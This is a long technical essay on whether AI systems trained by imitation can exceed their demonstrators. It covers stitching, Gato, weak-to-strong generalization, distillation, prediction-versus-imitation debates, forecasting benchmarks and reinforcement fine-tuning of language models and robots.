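On the map, two runs pass through exactly the same point, but this rarely happens in complicated tasks. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path almost never does. When paths don't cross, even Q-learning can pass values between runs only if its network gives similar values to similar states. If stitching depends on generalization anyway, a network that generalizes well might be able to stitch without passing values back from state to state.

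They tested this with agents that carry boxes around a small grid. One group of methods updated its estimates from the next state's estimate, as Q-learning does. The other group, Monte Carlo methods, learned from what followed in the same run, similar to using a return-to-go. The usual view is that Monte Carlo methods cannot stitch trajectories together.

In one test, the agents learned to move boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. Q-learning did this almost perfectly with one box, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. But Q-learning did worse as the researchers added boxes, and it never succeeded with four. An agent that moves one box to the final quarter too early creates an arrangement it has never seen, and then fails much as a clone does after its first mistake.

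In another test, the agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. This time, most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well as in training. The researchers also replaced the standard network of two 256-unit layers with one of eight 1,024-unit layers. The larger network narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both groups of methods, and it made more difference than the choice between the groups.

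The result weakens the view that stitching requires value estimates to pass from state to state, but it does not show that a large imitator would stitch. The agents learned from their own behaviour over 500 million steps, and they chose actions by estimated value instead of copying a demonstrator. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also tried the larger networks only on the task with a box already in place, where every test arrangement also occurs in training, and not on the diagonal task, where Q-learning had failed.

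Work from 2026 suggests that learning values is not enough for stitching. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on datasets of short runs, which an agent must join to reach distant goals. When the task required stitching, three earlier value-learning methods scored 18.6%, 19.1% and 36.9% lower, while the paper's own method scored 1.1% lower. That method also learns values, but it depends on an internal representation that generalizes across states. *QHyer* (2026) keeps the imitation loss of the Decision Transformer but replaces the return with an estimated action value, which a separate network learns directly, without passing estimates from state to state. In a medium-sized ant maze, its agent joined segments of different runs and reached the goal, as did IQL. A related model that still conditioned on returns failed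 to identify where to switch between runs. This is a single illustrated maze, but it suggests that a model trained by imitation can stitch if its labels contain information from more than one run.

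## What larger models and broader data add

Real models have to generalize to situations their data do not cover, and they usually do this better when they are larger and trained on more varied data. People who expect this to let an imitator exceed its demonstrators may mean any of three things.

- One model can hold the combined knowledge of many demonstrators and so know more than any one of them. This is pooled breadth.
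- Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so training may go on improving a model that already writes as well as its demonstrators.
- A large enough model may develop abilities that none of its demonstrators had.

Few people dispute pooled breadth, so most of the argument is about prediction and new abilities.

### Pooled breadth

Alongside Gato, Reed and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent on each of the 50 robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark, and recorded their behavior. They then trained a single network of 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, on all the recordings. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on average, and they believe it was the first agent to come close to 100% on all 50 tasks at once. Because each demonstrator had learned only one task, the network could do more than any of them without having to beat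 one at its own task.

Branwen makes the same point about language models. A large model has memorized more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any person, even if a specialist is better at one or two of those languages. But a model that predicts well will write like a beginner when it continues a beginner's forum post, so its wider knowledge may not show.

The researcher Chris van Merwijk suggested that, with unlimited size and data, a model's simplest representation of many people's writing might have two parts. One is a single idealized reasoner, better than any human at reasoning, writing and recalling facts. The other is a set of memorized constraints that lower the reasoner to the level of a particular group or context by adding its biases, mental limits and gaps in knowledge. The reasoner's full ability might then appear in contexts unlike the training data, or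 after a little further training. Van Merwijk took the idea from a speculative account of why very large networks generalize well, in which they store a simple model of the data and a separate table of exceptions. He had thought about his suggestion for a minute or two and did not consider it particularly likely. Another commenter objected that, on this account, smaller networks should learn the simple part without the exceptions and so reason better than larger ones.

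Branwen thought that a modest version of the claim had to be true, at least for facts and programming, because denying it would mean believing that no prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could ever reach the pooled knowledge. Van Merwijk answered that a weaker denial was plausible, namely that no single prompt reaches all of it because some of the knowledge comes out only when the prompt reads as if, say, an American gun-rights activist had written it. Branwen thought that nobody can deduce how far the effect goes, so researchers have to measure it.

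### Gato at three sizes

Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters and scored each as a percentage of the expert's performance, averaged over all the kinds of task. With the same amount of training data, larger models came significantly closer to the experts, but the largest was still below them on most tasks. Reed and colleagues stopped at 1.18 billion because a bigger network would have been too slow to control a real robot.

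Gato outperformed a demonstrator after further training on block stacking, where a robot arm has to put a red block on a blue one. The original training data left out five sets of block shapes. The researchers fine-tuned Gato on recordings of another agent stacking those shapes and compared the two agents' success rates. With 10 recorded episodes, Gato matched the demonstrator. With 100 or 1,000, it outperformed the demonstrator both in simulation and on the real robot, and with 5,000 it fell back to about the demonstrator's level.

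The fine-tuning went beyond plain imitation, however. Gato's original stacking data contained only successful stacks, but Reed and colleagues now kept the failures and conditioned the model on each episode's return, so it could learn to repeat the demonstrator's successes. Size also seems to have helped, because the smaller versions of Gato needed more episodes and the 79-million-parameter version did clearly worse.

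Broad training also made new skills easier to learn. All of Gato's robot training data showed red blocks being stacked on blue ones. A person then used a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a clone trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. The benefit depended on the new task resembling the old ones. On the Atari game Boxing, which the researchers had held out of the training data, a network trained from scratch seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones. They suggest that the game's images look too different from the rest of the data.

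The clearest evidence that the data still determine how well an agent plays comes from the Atari specialist, a network of Gato's full size trained only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with Gato's 23. On the other seven, the agents that supplied the data were also below the average human. The specialist was superhuman only on games where its demonstrators were too. This does not rule out small gains over the demonstrators, because the comparison only shows whether each agent beat the average human.

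### Students stronger or weaker than their teachers

Gato learned from specialists that were mostly better than it was. In late 2023, a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns tried the reverse, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a small language model on questions with correct answers, had it answer new questions, and then trained a much larger model to imitate those answers, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap the larger model closed between the small model's score and the score the larger model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 90%, a larger model that reaches 75% by imitation has closed half of the gap.

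The large models consistently beat the small ones they imitated. In one case the student was GPT-4 and the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, which is four years older. An added training term let the student keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed, and the student came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Imitation closed much less of the gap between the small and large models when the task was to judge which chatbot reply people would prefer.

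These students exceeded the model that labelled their data, but they had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. They probably learned which task to do from the weak labels and got the skill from the earlier training. The experiment supports van Merwijk's guess that a little further training can bring out abilities a model already has. It is much weaker evidence that a model can exceed the people whose writing it learned from.

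Training on a strong model's output does not guarantee a strong model either. Also in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's replies. The models learned ChatGPT's style far better than its ability. Human raters judged them competitive with ChatGPT, but on more targeted tests they closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training replies covered heavily.

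Later work on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has passed on much more of the teacher's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, which writes out long solutions before it answers. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, below R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size trained directly on rewards solved only 47%. One likely reason the student did better is that it could copy the teacher's working as well as its conclusions.

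### Whether predicting a text is harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also disputes the limit claim, for a different reason. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting all the text on the internet keeps getting harder beyond the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts.

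One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a product of two primes and then the primes. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and write "8,051, 83, 97", but a model reads from left to right, so it has to find the factors from the product. A model that knows only that the next number is a two-digit prime, and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 possibilities, has a loss of about 3.0 at that point. A model that can factor has a loss of almost zero. Training therefore rewards the ability to factor, even if none of the writers could do it. For primes hundreds of digits long, no known method of factoring the product is practical on today's computers. The same applies to lists of passwords and their hashes, which are scrambled versions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse.

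The example is consistent with the proof that a perfect imitator matches the average performance in the data. Every line in the list is correct, so a perfect predictor would also get every line right, but it would have to factor the products, which no demonstrator could do. The writers had information the model lacks, because they chose the primes before they wrote the product. Unlike the robot without a radio, a capable enough model could work out the missing information, because the product determines its factors.

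Yudkowsky also gives less exotic examples. A paper's results section reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Some text took its writers hours or days, but a model has to predict each word in a single pass through its layers. A model also learns to predict people's mistakes, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows someone well enough to guess and perform their errors need not be as error-prone as the person she plays.

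Tom Shlomi, replying under Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If a collection of chess games lists the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when the text begins by saying that White wins. This is return conditioning, so it has the same weakness when the requested result goes beyond the data. Another commenter thought that a model trained on human games would learn only human chess and that Stockfish would easily beat it. The ChessFormer results partly fit both views, since two of the networks surpassed the best players in their data but stayed far below a top engine.

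### What a limited model learns

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a predictor could in the limit become much smarter than humans, but he doubted that the difficulty of the task meant much for models far from that limit. He gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that, and the difficulty of the game it was trained on does not show that it is very capable.

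Christiano also asked where a model's ability comes from. To forecast how a news story will turn out, a model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning through the question step by step. If the second method works better, the model is getting part of its ability from reasoning steps it copied from people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically relevant tasks. He expected AI to transform the world well before models no longer needed such steps.

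Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, accepted that next-word prediction has no ceiling at human level but rejected Yudkowsky's claim that it is harder than being a human. He argued that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task is just as unbounded. His example was a friend who had worked on data from the particle collider used to discover the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of a huge number of collisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people predict sense data in the same way that language models predict words. Kulveit thought the real differences between people and models lie in the data they receive and how they use limited resources.

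A limited model has to use its capacity where it lowers the loss most. If one token in a billion is a factor of a large number, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 0.000000003. Lowering the loss by 0.001 on a tenth of all tokens would reduce the average more than 30,000 times as much. One commenter observed that training gives the same weight to predicting "capital" after "Nairobi, the" as to predicting "Kenya" after "Nairobi, the capital of", although people care much more about the country. Kulveit applies the same reasoning to mistakes. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, so the model may have to think like the person it imitates. A sensible predictor would not try to guess random errors.

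Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had been answering the narrower argument that AIs trained on human text have no use for abilities that humans lack. He was not claiming that the human task would be easier if humans had to do it perfectly. On this reading, he and his critics agree that training keeps rewarding improvement past human level, and that how far a particular model gets depends on its size, its data and how well its training works.

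One commenter raised a different objection, summarizing an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model may predict human text very well and still write badly at length, because its errors compound as they do in Ross and Bagnell's analysis. For example, if it wrongly states in a chess commentary that White has lost a queen, it will then predict text that would follow such a loss. Other commenters replied that people also make mistakes when they analyse a game, and that they notice and correct them.

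### Tests against human experts

The results section of a paper is the easiest of Yudkowsky's examples to test, because researchers can compare a model's predictions with those of scientists who have not seen the results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) does this with a test called BrainBench, which uses 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the findings, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The test is to pick the real abstract. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the words of each version and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice, instead of asking it a question.

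The models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the 171 human experts' average of 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. The experts did only slightly better, at 66.2%, on the fifth of answers for which they had rated their own expertise highest.

Several details connect the result to imitation. Models trained only to predict the next word did better than versions trained further as chatbots. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. The researchers also trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items, and it too beat the experts. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 3%. Above a modest size, then, the advantage seems to come from training on many papers, which pools the knowledge of many researchers. But predicting unseen results is a new skill,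 since the papers reported results that researchers already had.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. Scores were no higher for abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in some form before training. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the description of the methods and not just detecting unnatural wording. Items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so the skill does not depend on reading as humans do.

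AI research gave a similar result, but only after special training. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas had performed better in published experiments. Ordinary models did no better than chance, even when they could search earlier papers. After training on 6,000 past pairs with known results, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On 45 pairs from language research, the trained system got 29 right, a majority vote of five experts got 22, and the best expert on each topic got a combined 27. In Christiano's terms, the model did best when it predicted the outcome directly. Training it to write out its reasoning first left it at chance, though the reasoning it trained on was its own and probably poor.

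*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, and its results are much less favourable to the models. Its 405 questions come from experiments in physics, biology and chemistry published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, but most require a free-form or numerical answer. Experts got about 20% right and the models between 14% and 26%. Scores on Scale AI's leaderboard for the test run from 14.7% for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to 25.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The newest models listed date from late 2025, and most of them had also trained on rewards or human ratings, so the comparison doesn't test imitation alone.

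Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and the models to rate how predictable each answer was without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right around 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, however, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. Luo and colleagues measured that confidence from the models' internal probabilities. They warn that asking models to state their confidence in words may be less reliable. Models may therefore contain better information about their own accuracy than their answers show.

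AI systems have nearly caught up with the best people at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question on the same questions, a gap well within chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The top ForecastBench systems can search for news and combine several models, so their success does not show how much of this skill comes from predicting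 text.

### Models with a cutoff date

It is hard to tell whether a modern model has discovered something or seen it in its training data. One solution is to train a model only on old text and test it on what came later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text written before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

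They also tested models of this kind on Python, a programming language from 1991. The models saw a few example programs, had 100 attempts at each problem, and solved some of the problems. None of their demonstrators had written Python, so the data did not contain this ability. It is a modest one, though, because a bright person in 1930 could presumably also have learned something from the examples.

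Making a great discovery would be a harder test for such a model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a similar experiment by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model on text from before 1900. He gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory, along with the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein. At one point the model proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, and it tended to repeat phrases from old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

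A success would have needed careful checking. According to 张, the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, because historical records contain wrong dates and people introduce errors when digitizing them. The failures don't show what a much larger model could do with the same texts, since Hla's model was one independent researcher's project and even the 1930 model is very small by current standards.

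Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues tested more directly whether prediction leads a model to the process behind the data, as Yudkowsky and Sutskever suggest it can. They gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned regularities that worked in particular cases, but when the researchers looked for the law it was using, they found a different and incorrect one for each system.

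In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though it still drew on ideas in the mathematical literature. The disproof shows that an AI system can do something that nobody in its data had done. But today's leading systems also learn from rewards, so the disproof is not evidence of what imitation achieves alone.

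## Learning from reward after imitation

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes a model that learned by imitation and trains it further on rewards for its own behaviour. Developers use it on today's leading language models and a growing number of robots. Few people doubt that it can make an agent better than its demonstrators, because it did so at Go in 2016. People disagree about how much of the gain is new and how much the model had already learned from its demonstrations.

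### What the reward adds

Suppose there is a gap between two shelves on the way to the charging dock. Driving through it cuts the trip to two moves and gives a return of 8, but the operator never tried it. Because the clone copies the operator imperfectly, it strays into the gap on about one run in 100. More imitation training would make this rarer, since no demonstration goes through the gap.

Training on reward makes it more common. REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, updates the network after each run by

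$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *θ* is the network's parameters, *η* is a small step size, *R* is the return of the run and *b* is the average return of recent runs. If *R* − *b* were always 1, this update would be behaviour cloning with the robot's own run as the demonstration. The robot averages about 5.4, so a left-hand run gets a weight of 0.6, a right-hand run −2.4 and a run through the gap 2.6. Each run through the gap makes another more likely, and eventually the robot earns 8 almost every time, while the best trajectory in the demonstrations earned 6. The robot could not have learned from the operator's records that the gap is worth using, because that information comes only from trying it.

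The robot does have to try it, though, and in many tasks an agent that starts from random behaviour never reaches a reward. If a run on the route with 20 forks earns a reward only when every choice is right, a robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million runs. A clone that is right 80% of the time at each fork still fails on most runs, but it succeeds on about 1.2% of them, so 1,000 attempts give it about 12 successes to learn from.

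### How a rare skill becomes a common one

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this division of labour on a small puzzle. The model sees a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product, called the parity. The training data contain long demonstrations, which write out the running product after each number and end with the answer, and short ones, which give only the answer. All are correct.

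Learning parity in one step is extremely hard for neural networks, because flipping any single number flips the answer, so no part of the list gives a hint. The running product is easy to learn because each step only multiplies the last result by the next number. The model therefore learns the long demonstrations and guesses on the short ones. If a quarter of the demonstrations are long, it writes a long, correct answer 25% of the time and guesses otherwise, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

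A low temperature helped the chess networks but makes this model worse. Every long answer begins by copying the first number of the list, and half of the guesses happen to match that number too. The model's first token is therefore the first number 62.5% of the time, but only 40% of the answers that start this way (25 out of 62.5) continue. Stopping is more probable, so at zero temperature the model copies the first number, stops, and is right half of the time. Continuing becomes more probable only when more than one in three demonstrations is long. Below that threshold, with lists of 50 numbers, transformers still did no better than guessing after nearly 13 million training sequences.

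Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to rewards. In the simplest version, the model samples answers, the software keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those with the ordinary next-token loss. All of the long answers pass the check, but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double in every round:

$$p_{n+1} = \frac{2p_n}{1 + p_n}$$

A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. A share of 1% takes six rounds to cross it, and a share of 0.1% takes nine. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the number of sequences used for imitation, and the typical answer grew from one step to 50.

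The model's 100% accuracy matched but did not exceed that of its demonstrations, which were all correct. After imitation alone, it scored far lower because it could not learn the short demonstrations. Reward training then made it favour the kind it could learn. A jump from chance to 100% after reward training can therefore occur even when the demonstrations already contained the skill.

The same team found the limits of the method when they taught small transformers to multiply. With five-digit numbers and worked steps in a quarter of the examples, accuracy rose from about 0 to 100% after reward training. With seven-digit numbers and worked steps in a tenth of the examples, the network never learned the worked steps from imitation, and reward training failed because there were no successes to reinforce.

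Tsilivis and colleagues also tried a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. Only 5% of its examples included the reasoning. Training with rewards quickly raised its performance to that of a copy that had imitated the reasoning for every problem. Its performance then rose further, with solutions unlike those in the examples. The researchers suggest that this further improvement draws on the text the model was trained on before the experiment, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

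### AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Minecraft

DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) began with a network that learned to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server, and got 57% of them right. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only by imitation. The complete program also searched through possible continuations, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

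AlphaGo's search worked better with move suggestions from the imitation network than with those from the stronger network. DeepMind's explanation was that people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started from random play, learned only from winning and losing, and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. Go suits this approach because every game has a winner, so even a game between two random players produces a reward.

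In StarCraft II, players manage an economy and an army in real time. For AlphaStar (2019), DeepMind trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by fairly good players, and then wins by players rated above 6,200. The imitator's average rating was about 3,700, better than 84% of ranked players but far below the players it had last copied. Reward training against a league of other agents raised its rating to between 5,800 and 6,300, depending on which of the game's three races it played. That is above 99.8% of ranked players. Reward training therefore recovered most of the skill lost in imitation, but only AlphaStar's best rating passed 6,200. The agent did far worse without human data, and DeepMind penalized it throughout reward training for straying too far from the imitator.

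OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) tested learning from reward in a setting where random play earns almost nothing. It trained a network on 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, using a second network to infer which keys the players had pressed. It then rewarded the trained network for collecting the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player many minutes and thousands of actions. An agent that started from random weights never learned to gather wood reliably. The pretrained agent made an iron pickaxe in 80% of its ten-minute episodes, found diamonds in 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, so the agent was ahead on the first two but well behind on the diamond pickaxe.

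### Robots that practise

According to *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), robot policies trained by imitation can at best match their data. This is too strong as a general claim, because ChessFormer beat its best demonstrators without any reward. But it fairly describes most robots, which fall short of their demonstrators and gain little from voting.

Researchers at the company Physical Intelligence build vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot's arms. The company's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), says it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time from demonstrations alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the task in question, and then practises in a loop.

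1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong.
2. A separate network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. It treats a failure as an enormous number of steps.
3. The value function estimates each action's advantage, here how much closer it brought the end than expected. The software turns this into a positive or negative mark, and always marks the operator's corrections as positive.
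4. The model trains on all the data with the mark in its instructions, and the researchers then ask it for positive actions, as with the humanoid robots of ROVE.

Suppose a robot is making espresso and the value function predicts that it needs 4,000 more steps to finish. The robot spends 50 steps picking up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. If the prediction is then 3,900, the advantage is 4,000 − 50 − 3,900 = +50. If the robot has gripped the portafilter at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 4,300, the advantage is −350. The model learns to avoid that grip even though the failure comes much later, when the portafilter doesn't fit into the machine.

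Unlike the Decision Transformer, the model also trains on its own attempts. Each round adds more of them, so the best behaviour in its data can improve.

The final model succeeded on more than 90% of attempts at every task except folding varied laundry. Successes per hour more than doubled for espresso and varied laundry, and Amin and colleagues report that failures fell by about half. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections, raised output by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

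The announcement reports a larger gain on espresso, with the success rate more than doubling. If a rate more than doubles and ends above 90%, the failure rate must fall at least fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's "about half". The paper's figure is safer to quote. Neither source gives a score for a person doing the same tasks with the same arms, so these results show how much practice improves an imitator but not whether it passed its demonstrators.

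Another team at the company did make that comparison. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, worked on four jobs that need millimetre precision, including driving a screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. They trained a model on one to ten hours of remote-controlled demonstrations for each job and then froze it. A small second network learned to adjust the frozen model's movements by maximizing

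$$Q(x, a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

Here *ã* is the movement that the frozen model proposes, *a* is the adjusted one and *Q* estimates the reward still to come. A success counts for less the later it arrives, so the network is rewarded more for succeeding quickly. The second term keeps the network close to what the model learned by imitation. Removing that term reduced performance more than any other change the researchers tried.

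After 15 minutes to five hours of practice data per job, the robot was up to three times as fast on the hardest part, and its success rate with the screw rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet cable, half of its insertions were faster than any demonstration, so it had passed the best trajectory in its data on speed, the highest of the three marks. The imitator would approach the port, back off, readjust and try again. The practised robot pushed the connector in and, if it caught, kept up the pressure and wiggled it, which no demonstration showed. A version that learned only from the operators' corrections succeeded about as often but gained much less speed.

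The comparison covers only the few seconds of insertion, and the demonstrators were controlling a robot remotely, which people do slowly. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had operators hold the robot's arms and move them directly, then trained an ordinary clone on 50 demonstrations per task. The clone unstacked two cups in 4.0 seconds and put a battery into a remote control in 5.7, compared with 8.8 and 17.9 seconds for a clone of remote-controlled demonstrations. It also succeeded more often. The operators had worked to a timer of four seconds on the cups and six on clearing a table, which took the clone 6.8, so the clones moved at about the speed of their data. Better demonstrations can therefore provide some of the speed that reward training provides, and it is easier to beat a remote-controlled demonstration than a person working by hand.

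Other teams report similar gains. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) limited practice to ten minutes of robot data per task and used no human help during training. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) got feedback from a learned model of what the cameras should show next. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

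| Test | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a screw | 20% | 65% |
| Real robot tasks, ten minutes of practice each | 42% | 97% |
| Four real robot tasks, feedback from a learned model | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| LIBERO, starting from the model π0 | 93.4% | 97.2% |
| LIBERO, starting from the model OpenVLA | 91.8% | 99.2% |

Xiao and colleagues use rewards to train a small specialist for each task, record it at work, and then train the general model to imitate the recordings. DeepMind made Gato in a similar way, but here the general model starts each recording and the specialist takes over partway, so the data include recoveries from the general model's mistakes. Recordings of the specialists alone were too uniform, and the researchers warn that a model trained on them risks becoming less robust. Their results suggest that the limits of imitation matter less if engineers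 can use rewards to train better demonstrators.

### Whether rewards give language models new abilities

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a clean test of learning from reward. It took a language model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in a set format, without giving it any worked solutions. During this training the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to over 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

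Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether such gains reflect new ability. In an April 2025 paper, they gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reward training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. The reward-trained models solved almost no problems that the original models could not, and the original models assigned fairly high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training draws out reasoning the original model already has, while narrowing its range.

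The measure is easy to state. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p* is 0.5% on a problem, a model will almost always fail in one attempt but will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 1,000. Reward training might raise *p* to 60% on many problems and lower it from 0.5% to zero on a few. The model would then be much more useful but score lower on Yue's measure.

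Critics made three objections.

- Some of the successes are luck. Answers in the competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning, and found the reward-trained models ahead at every number of attempts. Yue's team had checked some of the hardest solutions by hand and found mostly valid reasoning, so the two groups disagree about how much luck matters.
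- The training may have been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained one succeeded.
- The tasks may have required nothing new. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters and then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model went on to apply longer chains than it had practised. Rewarding it for single operations didn't produce this skill, and neither did imitating its own correct answers on pairs.

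It is hard to prove that a model could not do something before training. The software agent of Light and colleagues began to solve two tasks after 64 failed attempts at each. But a model that succeeds 1.75% of the time, as the agent later did on one of these tasks, would still fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. The 2026 robot of Xu and colleagues is better evidence because it wiggles a cable, which differs in kind from anything in the demonstrations. Still, the frozen model may have had some small probability of doing this.

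AlphaGo Zero shows that learning from reward can create skill as well as draw it out, since it began with random play and finished stronger than any human. Researchers still dispute how far particular training runs on language models go beyond drawing out existing skill. The parity result suggests why the two sides can disagree about similar runs. If the odds of a behaviour double every round, 20 rounds multiply them by about a million, so a behaviour that the original model would produce once in a million attempts becomes about as likely as not. Under Yue's measure, this would count as drawing out existing skill if the test allowed a million attempts, and as a new ability if it stopped at a thousand. A user who gets one attempt, and has no way to pick the right answer out of a million, would see a model that has learned something.

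### Silver and Sutton on the end of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make a general case for learning from rewards. They argue that training on human data has greatly improved AI but cannot take it beyond human ability in important fields. In mathematics, programming and science, AI developers have used most of the high-quality data or soon will, and progress from such data is slowing. New theorems and technologies are also, by definition, absent from existing human data.

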